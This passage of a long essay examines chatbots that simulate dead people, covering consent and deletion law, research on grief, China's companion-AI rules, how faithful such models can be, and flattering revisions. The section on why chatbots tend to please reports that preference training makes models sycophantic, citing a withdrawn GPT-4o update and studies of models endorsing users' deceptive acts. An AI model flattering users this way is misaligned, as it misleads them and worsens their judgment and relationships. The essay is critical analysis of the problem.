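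Satire remains legal, and Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) notes that the exception also covers parody and political or social criticism, unless the imitation is misinformation that poses serious dangers to others. Stampe told B.T. that the courts would have to draw the line and that this would be hard.

The bill is aimed at sharing, so it would do little about a chatbot that one mourner uses alone. The bill may also not cover a model that only writes text, because such a model imitates neither a face nor a voice. A person who never consented to being imitated can't do so after she dies. If her heirs may consent in her place, as they can with inherited copyrights, they could permit what she refused.

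Denmark is putting these rules into its copyright act. *Copyright or personality rights?* (Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro, 2026) calls this choice "fundamentally flawed both conceptually and teleologically", meaning that it fits neither the ideas behind copyright nor its purpose. The choice matters for the dead because copyright is designed for owners who sell and bequeath their works, whereas under a personality right the person's own wishes can still count after the heirs take over, as in the Dietrich ruling.

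### "Do not bot me"

Lawyers have proposed several ways to give a refusal more force. In *Governing Ghostbots* (2023), Edwards, Harbinja and McVey suggest an enforceable "do not bot me" clause that people could add to a paper or digital will. They are concerned with dignity and privacy as well as money. Index on Censorship quotes them asking whether a ghostbot might harm the dead person's "antemortem persona".

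The clause would suit the mother, because she could forbid generated speech and still allow the archive. But it needs the backing of a statute, because wills mainly dispose of property and courts have often treated other instructions in them as mere requests. In 1882 an English court held that a man's executors did not have to follow his directions about cremation, since nobody owns a corpse and so he could not dispose of his own. A new law would have to make the clause binding on companies too, and give them a way to learn about it, since a company running a chatbot service wouldn't otherwise know about a will kept in a solicitor's safe. People without wills would need another place to record the same refusal.

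The executor is the obvious person to enforce the clause, but an executor who wants the model, like the mother's son, would have to sue himself. The mother could instead name a friend or a lawyer to enforce it, provided the statute gave that person standing to sue even though they inherit nothing.

### A right to deletion

Haneman (2025) proposes a twelve-month right to deletion, which would cover the data used to build a simulation but not the simulation itself. Haneman thinks existing law probably deals well enough with unauthorised commercial uses, so the proposal focuses on ordinary people's data.

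Deletion has a practical advantage over a ban on chatbots, because a company can check whether it has erased an account more easily than a court can decide whether a sentence imitates somebody. Deletion would also fill a gap in the American rules on digital assets, which, Peacock notes, do not require companies to offer permanent deletion.

However, if the mother's representative used the right to deletion to erase everything, he would also erase the archive she wanted. To keep it, he would have to save the recordings first and keep them away from anyone who might train a model on them. Deletion also comes too late if a relative has already built the model, unless the right covers the model itself. It would not remove the daughter's own copies either.

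A representative who wants a chatbot can let the twelve months pass. A law could prevent this by letting people order deletion in advance, so that a company would have to delete the data once it learned of the death, without waiting for a relative to ask. France's directives on erasure already come close to this.

### A right to be left dead

In *A Right to Be Left Dead*, Mark Bartholomew prefers to start from property law. Claims based on dignity mostly end when the person dies, while claims that protect consumers can continue indefinitely. Property falls in between, since it normally passes to heirs but the law sometimes lets the owner prevent this. People may be buried in their jewellery, and President James Garfield legally spent part of the 79 days between his shooting and his death destroying his papers. Sperm and eggs are a closer comparison, because heirs can inherit them only with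 clear proof that the person wanted to have children after death.

The comparison with sperm and eggs supports an opt-in rule for persona models. The other comparisons support less than they seem to. When Garfield burned a letter, nobody could read it again. But if a woman extinguishes the right to control her likeness, the likeness still exists and nobody has the power to stop people from using it. She needs the right to stop such uses to outlast her, while the power to license them ends. Legislators could write such a right, but it would resemble the German rule more than ordinary property.

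Bartholomew's plan includes instructions in a will, a time limit and a requirement of prior exploitation. If the last condition means people must have made money from their identity while alive, the right would protect a film star but not the mother or Jennifer Ann Crecente. Property law also lets courts set aside instructions that waste resources or restrict what living people can do. A ban on chatbots should usually survive that test, because it destroys nothing the family already has.

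Whoever inherits the right would decide whether to enforce it, so a family that wanted the model could choose not to. A trustee with no share in the profits would be a better enforcer, and so would a charity, although the charity might one day want the income.

### When nobody in the family objects

All three proposals therefore need an enforcer from outside the family. A public regulator could do this when the dead person named nobody. It could keep a register of refusals, require memorial services to check it before they build a model, and fine those that don't. The regulator would catch the company that approached the son, because such a company asks for the dead person's name and recordings and signs a contract.

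It would be much less likely to catch the daughter. She can paste her mother's messages into a general chatbot without giving a surname, and the provider would have to identify her mother from those messages to find the refusal. Providers could ask users whether the person had objected, but the daughter could lie. The remaining option is to inspect private conversations or search mourners' phones, which would invade many people's privacy to enforce the wishes of the few who had objected before they died.

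## What bereaved users want, and what is good for them

If nobody can stop the daughter from making the chatbot, its effect on her matters. It needs only seconds to produce the apology she wants. When she is calmer, she might decide that an apology she had to prompt is worth nothing, or that she doesn't want to spend her evenings asking for more of them. Even then, she could be wrong about what will help her over the next few years, just as people are often wrong that drinking will help them after a funeral.

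Providers can most easily learn what users want in the moment, because they record users' requests and time spent. They could also ask users what they would endorse on reflection. Learning what helps mourners requires following them over time.

### Continuing bonds and prolonged grief

An older view, often attributed to Freud, held that mourners recover by detaching themselves from the dead so that they can form new attachments. In 1996 Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman challenged this view, arguing that a lasting relationship with the dead, which they called a continuing bond, can be part of healthy mourning. A widow might cook her husband's recipes or ask herself what he would have said. The relationship changes because she accepts that he is dead, but it needn't end. Krueger and Osler (2022), in *Communing with the Dead Online*, base their case for persona models on the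 continuing-bonds view. That view doesn't imply that every bond is good for the mourner, and some critics of persona models also accept it.

Lindemann describes prolonged grief disorder as extreme distress at the separation, preoccupation with the loss, and an inability to function in major life roles, lasting many months or years. The World Health Organization's diagnostic manual requires at least six months of such grief, and the American one a year for adults. So a man who talks with a model of his wife every night in the month after her funeral doesn't have the disorder, though he might be at risk of it.

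### The Colorado study

Manning and colleagues, at the University of Colorado Boulder, had their 16 participants try both the first-person and the third-person version in random order, for about twenty minutes each. Participants then compared the two in an interview. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that the system was a simulation.

Participants tended to prefer the first-person version because it felt more immediate. One man said it felt like talking with his grandfather. A woman whose grandmother had promised to visit her after death thanked the chatbot for keeping the promise. Another said she was getting the closure she had badly needed.

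Some participants preferred the third-person version. A woman who had lost her mother chose it because the other version was "almost too real". Another participant found it more like her grandmother, who used to talk at people rather than with them. But it put off the man who had enjoyed talking with his grandfather. When the software introduced itself as his grandfather's representative, he felt that a stranger had come to speak for his grandfather.

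The main finding was that emotional fit mattered more to participants than factual accuracy. One chatbot got a stepfather's background right but opened with a greeting he would never have used, and his stepson couldn't get back into the conversation. A granddaughter noticed Spanish endearments that her grandmother never said, though she let them pass. Another participant was moved by an unexpected question: "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" Long replies spoiled the effect for a woman who was used to short texts.

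This finding may partly be due to the study's design. GPT-4 had only a short description of each person, so it had few facts to get right. Participants also asked about things they had forgotten or never knew, so they could not have caught a wrong answer. A mistake about something important, such as how the person died, might have ended the conversation as quickly as the wrong greeting did.

*AI 'ghosts' can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026) claims in its headline that the bots can comfort people even when they get the facts wrong. The study supports that for a single session. The researchers recruited participants aged 22 to 50 through social media and personal contacts. Ten had lost a grandparent, and none had lost a partner or a child. Only two of the deaths had happened within the past year. Replies took at least a minute to arrive, and a researcher checked each one. A new widow who gets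 instant, unchecked replies at night is in a very different position.

The interviews also show that people can enjoy a persona model and still have doubts about using it. One woman preferred the first-person version but worried about coming to rely on the voice. The stepson imagined using such a model for months and said, "I don't know if I would like the person I would become". Most participants worried more about other people becoming dependent than about becoming dependent themselves. They may have been right, but people tend to underestimate their own risks.

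### Evidence over a longer period

Interviews with people who already use chatbots cover more time. In 2023, Anna Xygkou and colleagues published interviews with ten mourners. Some had used a chatbot to simulate the dead person, and others had used one as a listener, a friend or an emotional coach. The longer-term users Li and Lan interviewed valued a private place to grieve without social pressure and a way to deal with unresolved feelings, but invented memories sometimes blurred with real ones. Neither study had a comparison group, and people who found the software upsetting had probably stopped using it and were less likely to volunteer.

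Claims that persona models heal people or trap them in grief are mostly predictions for now. Undark (2024) criticized the lack of evidence of benefit, and in 2026 Li and Lan were still calling for research on long-term effects, as were Manning and colleagues. To find out whether the models help, researchers would need to offer one to some mourners and not to others, follow both groups for a year or more, and compare their grief.

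Lindemann cites one hopeful case. A South Korean mother with prolonged grief met an avatar of her dead daughter once, in a scripted virtual-reality scene. She found it distressing but also comforting, and felt she could finally say goodbye. This is one person's experience, and a single scripted farewell differs greatly from a chatbot that is always available.

### Support or dependence?

Krueger and Osler argue that when a partner dies, the mourner also loses what they call habits of intimacy, such as telling the partner about the day, relying on them to calm a worry, and spending time together. A persona model may restore some of these habits. One user of the Roman Mazurenko chatbot regularly vented to it about work, and Mazurenko's mother said it helped her learn what her son had thought about various subjects. Krueger and Osler assume for the sake of argument that the dead person consented,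 so their case is only about the mourner.

They take seriously Stokes and Buben's worry that people will use such chatbots to replace the dead. Besides degrading the dead, replacement might deprive mourners of something valuable. Shelly Kagan thinks it is better to be pained by the loss of someone you love than indifferent to it, and Michael Cholbi thinks grief helps people learn who they are without the person they lost.

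Krueger and Osler give two reasons to think most users won't go that far. A chatbot offers only "thin reciprocity", since it can answer but has no life of its own to share, and users notice this. Users also engage in a kind of make-believe, much as people do when they imagine talking with dead friends. Kuyda, for example, knew she wasn't really talking with Mazurenko.

These replies describe how people used the chatbots of a few years ago, whereas Stokes was worried about later ones. A current model can make up an account of its day and recall what the user told it last week, which may make the gap harder to feel. People can also become dependent on something they know is make-believe, just as gamblers can know that a slot machine favours the house and still be unable to leave it.

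Lindemann discusses an example from Krueger and Osler's earlier work, in which Stella talks every night with a chatbot of her grandmother Jean. Lindemann agrees that the chatbot can regulate Stella's feelings but thinks this is also the danger. In ordinary mourning, the bond gradually becomes internal, a comforting sense of the dead person that nobody can take away. If Stella relies on the chatbot to sustain the bond, part of it remains outside her, and she cannot stop using the software without feeling that she is losing Jean again. The company that runs the chatbot could then raise the price or have it recommend a T-shirt to her.

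Lindemann also suspects that the chatbot makes it easier to pretend that the dead person isn't quite gone, and that its endless patience might make living people seem disappointing. She acknowledges that there is no empirical evidence on how such chatbots affect grief. Letters and graves are external too, and people who rely on them still seem to develop an inner bond. Lindemann points out that letters, unlike a chatbot, can't answer new questions, but this difference doesn't show that the answers do harm. Her commercial argument, that a company has power over a mourner if it controls something the mourner can't bear to lose, is stronger because it doesn't depend on any theory of grief.

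Regina Fabry and Mark Alfano take a position between these two. In *Chatting with the Dead* (Blog of the APA, 2024), they say persona models may help people regulate grief, but warn that nobody fully understands how the underlying systems work or how they can go wrong. In *AI immortality* (Medical Xpress, 2024), Fabry recommends automatic checks for users who are becoming too dependent, along with supervision by a grief counsellor or therapist. The checks would reduce users' privacy, because software would have to monitor how they mourn.

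Much of this disagreement stems from different views of what successful mourning is. *A pessimistic approach to griefbots* (2025) accepts that the chatbots regulate grief, but starts from the Freudian view and reaches a gloomier conclusion than Krueger and Osler. A model that keeps answering is an obstacle if mourners need to let go, but it may help some of them if they need to revise the relationship and the model leaves room for it to change.

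### Is regulation paternalistic?

Lindemann suggests classifying persona models as medical devices for treating prolonged grief disorder. Companies would have to show that their products were harmless and effective before selling them. Only people diagnosed with the disorder could use them, under professional supervision, which would exclude the newly bereaved.

Lindemann's account of dependence suggests that a rule to keep mourners from becoming dependent on a product would protect their ability to choose, because a mourner who no longer feels able to stop using it has already lost some of her freedom. This is a possible reply to the objection that such a rule is paternalistic, since adults may replay an old voicemail every night, visit a medium or talk to a photograph without a doctor's permission.

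This reply justifies some rules better than others. Few users would, on reflection, want advertisements in their mother's voice or a simulated husband who begs them not to log off, so banning these things overrides almost nobody's considered wishes. Requiring a diagnosis is harder to justify, because it would turn away many people who had thought carefully and still wanted to try a model, to prevent a harm nobody has yet measured. It would also be hard to enforce on general chatbots, which many mourners already use.

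A provider could also let users set their own limits in advance, such as one conversation a week or a date on which to stop. The stepson in Colorado might welcome that. He would need a way to change the limit later, perhaps after a day's delay, because people sometimes change their minds after careful thought. Members of the public interviewed for *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* thought such chatbots might bring comfort, but they also expected boundaries on their use and oversight by regulators.

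### China's rules on human-like services

At the end of 2025, Chinese regulators published draft rules on AI that imitates human personality and offers emotional interaction. According to Singer and Sheehan (2026), the draft targeted addiction and other psychological harms. It was especially strict about elderly users. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* explains that the draft barred providers from simulating an elderly user's relatives or specific acquaintances. Under this rule, a 75-year-old widow could not have used a service that simulated her husband, even if both of them had wanted it.

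The final rules, issued on April 10, 2026 and effective July 15, dropped that ban, so the widow may now decide for herself. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that providers must instead guide elderly users towards healthy use, display clear warnings and respond to requests for help.

The final text from the Cyberspace Administration of China (2026) bars providers from offering virtual relatives or partners to anyone under 18, even with a parent's consent. It never mentions the dead, but its general wording seems to prevent a company from offering a 16-year-old a simulation of her dead mother. This may be wise, since a child could find it harder to remember that the simulation isn't real. It also rules out a supervised farewell like the Korean mother's, if a company provides it as part of a continuing service.

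Several other provisions address dependence in users of any age. Providers may not design a service to replace social contact or make users dependent, or indulge users so much that their real relationships suffer. If someone shows signs of relying on the service too heavily, it must remind them that AI generates the replies. It must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, stop promptly when they ask to leave, and let them copy their chat records. A company that plans to close a service must give notice where it can.

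The provisions on leaving and closure address the kind of power that worries Lindemann. The reminders look less useful. Most mourners already know they are talking with software, and a two-hour limit would never affect someone who talks with a simulated husband for twenty minutes every night for years. Where no other law sets a penalty, fines go up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or twice that if a violation harms someone's life or health. That is little for a large company, though regulators can also order it to stop providing the service.

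The rules exclude services such as knowledge question-answering that involve no continuing emotional interaction. It is unclear how they apply when a mourner gives a general chatbot her father's personality, as many of Li and Lan's interviewees did with Doubao. Avatars may face further regulation. AFP's *Checking risks from AI avatars* (2026) reports on separate draft rules for "digital humans" like the one Zhang Xinyu had made of her father after he died of cancer.

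The rules on human-like services mainly protect the user. They contain no requirement that the dead person agreed to the simulation.

### When mourners disagree

A model that helps one relative can distress another. One of the Colorado participants found her conversation deeply meaningful but feared for her brother, who was still asking, "How could she do this to me?" She thought he might become addicted to looking for an answer and that none would ever be enough. Krueger and Osler report that Mazurenko's mother was grateful for the chatbot that simulated her son, while some of his friends had serious reservations. A writer for Modern Loss, whose father had died eight years earlier, grew angrier with every article about such products.

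*Thanabots, fantasy, and the ethics of mourning* (Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos, 2026) argues that users become attached to these systems when the systems embody aspects of the dead that are especially significant to the user. On this account, two siblings could react differently to the same chatbot of their mother because they valued different things about her. Giving each sibling a separate model might settle an argument about how she should sound, but it wouldn't help a sibling who thinks no model should exist.

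His objection is stronger if he has to encounter the model. If his sister plays their mother's cloned voice at a family dinner, he hears it without having chosen to, and he can reasonably ask her to stop. She loses little by using headphones. If she talks with the model in private, he may still hate knowing about it, but distress of that kind can't be enough to stop her, or he could also forbid her to visit a medium. He can still appeal to their mother's letter, but then he is defending his mother's wishes rather than his own.

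Manning and colleagues note that relatives may also disagree about who can authorise a model or restrict access to it. When a family shares a model, deciding to end it can be as difficult as deciding to make it. A son who holds the account and feels he has finished mourning could delete the model of his mother while his sister still talks with it every night, and she might feel that she was losing their mother again.

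## Being faithful to the person

Fidelity is how closely a model's output matches what the represented person said, believed or would have said. A model can match one of these and miss another, so two people who knew the person well can disagree about the resemblance and both be right. For example, a brother may complain that a model of his mother never makes her kind of joke, while his sister thinks it gives exactly the advice their mother would have given.

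### Words, manner, beliefs and guesses

Fredbot is faithful to recorded words because it answers only with exact quotations. But a real quotation can mislead out of context. For example, a mother might have texted her daughter "I forgave you ages ago" about a broken vase. If a chatbot used that sentence to answer a question about the daughter's divorce, it would quote the mother accurately but suggest she had forgiven something she wasn't writing about.

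A person's manner of speech is hard to copy. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, gave six models a few product reviews by each of 100 ordinary Amazon customers and asked for a review of something else in the same style. Software that compares authors accepted 32.5% of the imitations by Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the customer's own work, but at most 2.5% of those by any other model. Gemini's lead came largely from repeating the customers' sentences word for word. It repeated about 700 under each of two prompts, one of which told it not to copy, while the customers had repeated only 58 sentences between the two halves of their reviews. The models date from around January 2026, and newer ones may do better. However, the researchers picked customers with an unusually consistent style, so most people would probably be harder to imitate.

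Copying a dead person's voice and face isn't enough to be faithful to them. Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos describe a woman who uploaded pictures and videos of her dead mother. The resulting bot had the right voice and face but lacked her mother's "quirks and foibles and inner life".

A model can also sound wrong and still seem to get a person's outlook right. For Scientific American's *Can Digital Ghosts Help Us Heal?* (2025), a journalist made a bot of his father from about a dozen emails and letters and a 100-word description. The bot mentioned "the Parkinson's that plagued my later years", which struck him as the language of a news story, not of an old man born in an Algiers slum. When he asked why his father had always been so selfish, the bot replied that he had needed to fight to survive, and added, "It's hard to unlearn things that kept you alive." That did sound like his father, and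 it may be how the father saw his own life. But the son had written the description, and he may have been ready to hear such an answer.

Predicting what someone would have said about something new takes more than knowing their beliefs. For example, a retired headmaster who died in 2015 might have distrusted government orders and worried constantly about his pupils' health. A model could get both attitudes right and still get his view of the 2020 school closures wrong if nothing in his papers shows which would have mattered more to him.

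### Which version of the person?

Even a perfect copy would have to represent the person at a particular age. Someone might be a communist at thirty and a churchwarden at eighty. The latest valid will counts, and a similar rule seems reasonable for beliefs, unless dementia or another illness shaped the last ones. The rule suits manner of speech less well, because a widower who wants to hear his wife as she spoke when they married is also asking for someone she really was.

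A model that mixes a person's traits from different ages is worse than one that keeps to a single age. A model based on fifty years of a woman's letters could give her the politics of her thirties and the ailments of her eighties, though she never had both at once. In practice, the choice of age often depends on which records survive, and for many people those are mainly messages from their last few years.

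People also behave differently with different people. Justin Harrison, head of You, Only Virtual, told Hidden Brain's *Healing 2.0* that he had first wanted to teach a model everything his mother Melodi knew, starting with 3,800 pages of text messages. He changed his mind when his adoptive father recalled seeing him in hospital after a motorcycle crash. Harrison had been talking gibberish, but his father knew he was still himself because Harrison got annoyed with him in the usual way. Harrison decided he wanted to recreate "the dynamic between me and my mom" instead, and he says six to eight months of their messages were enough.

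Most of those messages were anxious, and so are the model's replies, which include questions about his rash and pleas for him to rest. The programme's host thought it sounded like an impoverished version of Melodi, while Harrison thinks the worrying is its most accurate feature. Harrison is the better judge, but only of the mother he knew, and mostly as she was in those months. The children she looked after as a school nurse would have known a different side of her.

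The MIT Press Reader's *Chatting With the Dead* describes how Eugenia Kuyda built a chatbot of Roman Mazurenko. She collected messages from his friends and relatives and left out what was too personal. Combining these messages gives a fuller picture of him than one person's messages would, but the chatbot can end up talking to his mother partly the way he talked to his friends.

Harrison also argues, as James Muldoon reports in an article carried by Stuff, that a version of a dead person is not authentic if it can't keep up with the times and respond to new information. Harrison has a point about news. Melodi would have reacted to her son's illness, and a simulated mother that asks every week about an exam he passed in March isn't much like her.

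But the argument is much weaker for changing the person's opinions than for telling them news. Suppose a woman died in 2005 opposed to same-sex marriage. Many Americans who agreed with her then have since changed their minds. Updating her view in the model means assuming she would have changed with her generation, and keeping it means assuming she would not have. Had she lived, a talk with a gay grandson or a sermon might have decided it. She had no such experiences after 2005, so any later change in the model has to come from something other than her own life.

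It often comes from the user, as it can with Harrison's model, which learns from their conversations. A model could instead learn about a wedding but keep the opinions it had at a stated date. That would address the part of his argument that is right. Fixed opinions wouldn't make the model inauthentic, just as a photograph isn't inauthentic because the person in it hasn't aged.

### How well models predict the living

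Researchers can't ask a dead person whether a prediction about them is right, but they can ask living people. They do this to test digital twins. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines a digital twin as a model built from one person's real responses and meant to answer new questions as that person would.

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) was an influential early test of whether a language model can answer questions as a particular person would. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The researchers put each transcript into a language model's prompt and had the model answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person. The model picked the person's own answer 69% of the time, compared with 27% for random guessing. When the participants retook the survey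 two weeks later, they repeated 81% of their answers. Dividing the model's score by theirs gives 0.85, the figure that later papers usually quote. A model given only each person's age, gender, race and politics scored 0.71 on the same measure, which means that much of the 0.85 didn't depend on the interview.

Twin-2K-500, a public dataset from 2025, contains more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that twins made from it reached 71.7% accuracy, about 87.7% of people's own consistency. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people, covering 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a certain article. Accuracy here means closeness on the answer scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the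 twin scores 0.833. The researchers also measured correlation across people, which is 1 if the twins' answers rise and fall exactly in line with those of the people they represent, and 0 if there is no such relation.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
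| All 500-plus answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

A twin given hundreds of a person's answers was about as accurate as one given 14 demographic facts, and the difference of 0.002 could easily be chance. But the answers did help the twin tell people apart. Suppose two people of similar background answer a question with 2 and 4. A demographic model might predict 3 for both. A twin given their earlier answers might predict 3 and 5, which is still off by one point each time but puts the two people in the right order.

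Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1, and the other models they tried, including Gemini 3 Pro, did little better. The twins' answers were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they were supposed to represent. The twins were also too accurate, answering factual questions perfectly where people made mistakes, so a model of a grandfather who always got his dates wrong might get them right.

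A later revision of Park and colleagues' study, run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, is more encouraging. It compared simulations' answers for 200 participants with the participants' own answers and with those of a model that had no information about anyone. Given only demographic facts, the simulations agreed with the uninformed model more often (75%) than with the person (61%). Given the interview and survey answers, they agreed with the person more often (73%) than with the uninformed model (64%). The participants agreed with themselves 80% of the time. So with good material, a current model can learn a lot about a person's opinions.

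It did much worse at predicting what people do. In five games played for real money, which tested traits such as generosity and trust, none of the prompted simulations did better than predicting the average choice for everyone. The researchers suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how they act on them. A dead man's letters might have the same limitation.

The revision also shows that a model can predict someone's opinions nearly as well without a record of how they spoke. When the researchers reduced the interviews to bullet points, which removed each person's way of talking, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%.

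Persona models usually have to work from ordinary writing. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer people's personalities from text. GPT-4 did best, though its accuracy was limited. In many set-ups, the models' estimates stayed close to the population average. Such estimates can have a low average error because most people are fairly close to that average, but they would be least useful to the family of somebody unusual.

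### Why the scores don't carry over to the dead

In all of these tests, researchers could compare the prediction with the person's actual answer. A dead person can't give one, so a family can learn from the test scores only how well the method worked on other, living people, with different material and different questions.

How faithful a simulation can be depends heavily on the material available about the person. Participants in Park and colleagues' study spoke to an interviewer for two hours, but the interviews contained the answers to only about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four more in ten. For the rest, the model had to rely on what it had learned about people generally. Phone messages about lifts and shopping would often give it less to go on.

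Accuracy also depends on the questions asked, and a multiple-choice survey of attitudes contains nothing like "Were you ever sorry for how you treated me?" Average scores also hide differences between people. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so a model of a poor man with strong political views might be less accurate than the published score suggests.

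A builder can partly check a model by withholding some of the dead person's real messages and testing whether the model predicts them. This can catch a bad model but can't confirm a good one, because the withheld messages cover the same years, correspondents and subjects as the rest. A model that predicts what a woman wrote to her sister in 2018 may still be wrong about what she would have thought of her granddaughter's wedding in 2026.

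The family's recognition of the person isn't enough to show that the model is faithful. Relatives can spot a wrong nickname or a reply the person would never have given. But the Colorado mourners cared more about emotional fit than about facts, and on a new subject, relatives can only compare the model's guess with their own.

### When fidelity gives away a secret

The represented person often would not want more fidelity, although the discussion so far has suggested otherwise. Imagine a woman who sold her piano to pay her son's gambling debts. She promised him never to tell anyone, but she told her sister by text. When her daughter asked about the piano at the time, the woman said that nobody played it any more. After the woman's death, the sister and the daughter both put their messages into a shared family model, and the daughter asks it why her mother sold the piano.

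A reply that mentions the debts would be faithful to the facts, but the woman took care never to mention them. Her old excuse would be faithful to her words and probably to what she would have said, since she kept it up for years, but it is false. If the model refuses to discuss the piano, the daughter will guess there is a secret. A more accurate model would still face this problem, because even with the facts, her style and her values all correct, it would have to give one of these replies.

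A rule against mentioning the debts would help only if somebody knew to write it. Unless the woman set up the model herself, her sister has to explain the secret to whoever manages it, and that may be the daughter. Rules also don't cover what a model infers from other evidence, such as a bank notice and a string of apologies from the son. Morris and Brubaker give the example of a model that correctly infers and reveals the sexual orientation of someone who was closeted in life. If the inference were wrong, the model would spread a falsehood about that person, and the listener couldn't tell that it was false.

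They suggest that separate models for different audiences might reduce such risks. In the piano case, the sister and the daughter could each have a model that draws only on her own messages. The daughter's model would be a less complete record of her mother, but it would still be faithful to the way her mother chose to be with her. It would also protect the privacy of the son, who is alive and has his own stake in the promise. This arrangement would be harder to defend if the secret were an inherited disease that the daughter needed to know about.

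A dead person's private opinions about relatives raise a similar problem. Morris and Brubaker imagine a son who learns from a model of his father that the father strongly preferred the son's brother. The father may have felt that way and hidden it out of kindness, or he may have written it once, to a friend, after a bad Christmas. Software that searches old messages for the closest match to the son's question could build a reply around that one remark. No later message would correct it if the father soon stopped meaning it but had no reason to write that down.

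## Flattering revisions

A flattering revision makes the simulated person kinder, prouder of the user or otherwise more pleasing than the real person was. It can come from what users put in and leave out, from how they correct the model, and from chatbots' trained tendency to please. For example, a son would probably correct or stop using a model of his father that kept portraying his brother as the favourite child.

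A model's warmth is a revision only if it departs from how the dead person behaved. If a woman called her daughter "clever girl" all her life, a model that does the same is copying her. Often a revision shows only over many conversations. A father who praised his son perhaps twice in thirty years might well have said "good work" about a big promotion, so one such message is in character. A model that says it every evening is simulating a different man, even though the father could have written any one of the messages.

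### The Kardashian hologram

A flattering revision can be made without a chatbot. For Kim Kardashian's 40th birthday in October 2020, her husband, Kanye West, gave her a hologram of her father, the lawyer Robert Kardashian, who had died in 2003. The BBC reported in *Kanye West gives Kim Kardashian birthday hologram of dead father* that the figure danced, made jokes and told her that he was proud of her. It also told her that she had married "the most, most, most, most, most genius man in the whole world", though Robert Kardashian had died more than ten years before the wedding. According to VICE, the hologram also praised her for following him into the law and for supporting Armenian causes.

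Nobody has confirmed that West wrote the line about himself. In Dazed's *Meet the creators of the dystopian Kardashian hologram*, Daniel Reynolds of Kaleida, which made the hologram, was asked about this and said he couldn't really talk about it. But West commissioned the gift, and the compliment served him. Essence's *Kanye West Surprised Kim Kardashian With A Hologram Of Her Late Father* repeats a report that West had studied her father's mannerisms and worked in private jokes. If so, he took care to make the hologram accurate where his wife could check it, which would also have made the praise more convincing.

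The family watched the hologram of Kim Kardashian's father together, and she called it the most thoughtful gift of a lifetime. She filed for divorce less than four months later. In the recording, her simulated father still praises her former husband, whom her real father never knew as a son-in-law.

Everyone could see who had paid for it, and strangers online were soon joking about the line. A chatbot's compliment is harder to trace, because the user, the provider and the model's training may all have contributed to it.

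### What users leave out and what they correct

In Li and Lan's study, one woman left family shame out of her grandmother's model for the sake of privacy. She would have ended up with much the same model if she had only wanted her grandmother to seem nicer.

Corrections can also make the model either more accurate or more flattering. The user who told her father's model that he never used to talk that way may have been doing either, and the software receives the same instruction in both cases.

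Users also seem more likely to correct some mistakes than others. One of Manning and colleagues' participants accepted unfamiliar endearments, while a wrong greeting put another off. These are only two people, but if users generally object to cold mistakes and accept warm ones, a model that adjusts to their feedback will become warmer, even if its first mistakes were cold as often as warm.

### Why chatbots tend to please

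A language model that has only learned to continue text can simulate a cruel father as easily as a kind one. Companies then train it to give answers that people like. In the usual method, raters compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. The company trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict those choices and give each reply a score, then adjusts the language model so its replies score higher.

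If raters like agreeable replies slightly more than they should, training on their choices can turn that slight preference into a strong habit in the model. Suppose they choose the warmer of two replies 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In the standard mathematical version of the method, training multiplies the model's odds of giving the warmer reply by 1.5 to the power of 1/β, where β is a number the developers choose. A smaller β lets the model move further from its earlier habits. If the two replies were equally likely at the start and β is 0.1, the new odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. Real training doesn't reach this ideal result, and raters also reward accuracy.

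None of those raters knew the gruff father a user will later describe, so they couldn't reward a reply for being as cold as he was. A good description can make the model's replies more like his, but it has to counteract the training, and a user who types only "he was a quiet man who loved fishing" tells the model little about him.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering. It said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In their experiments, people who discussed a real quarrel with a flattering model became more convinced that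 they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers more highly, so a company that trains on such ratings has a reason to keep the flattery.

Those models were ordinary assistants and are now old. A more recent case involves a persona model, although the man it simulates is alive. Gaia Alari, an artist in Bergamo, built a replica of her 77-year-old father, Gabriele, with his help, and told the story to *The New Yorker* in July 2026. The blogger rawveg recounts in *The Better Father* that the replica offered apologies her father had never managed to give and listened without his defensiveness. It also recounted, as its own memories, episodes she had described to it. She wondered why she should still talk with her real father if the replica was better. We can't tell from her account how much of the difference came from training and how much from the material she and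 her father supplied. But it shows that a person can recognise a revision and still prefer it.

### From clearer memories to uncertain ones

Li and Lan asked what happens to users' own memories when they keep talking with such a model. Their 26 participants were 20 women and six men in China, aged 17 to 40, who had used a model for between one month and two years. Thirteen were simulating a grandparent and seven a parent. The other six had lost a boyfriend, an uncle, a brother, a teacher, a friend and an admired celebrity. The researchers interviewed participants by audio call for 40 minutes to an hour and sorted their answers into themes.

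At first the conversations tended to strengthen memories. Users typed in stories about the dead person, and those stories kept coming up in the model's replies. One woman said her memories of her grandmother had been vague when she tried to recall them alone, and that chatting had deepened them. The chats would reinforce only the stories she entered, so whatever she left out could fade by comparison.

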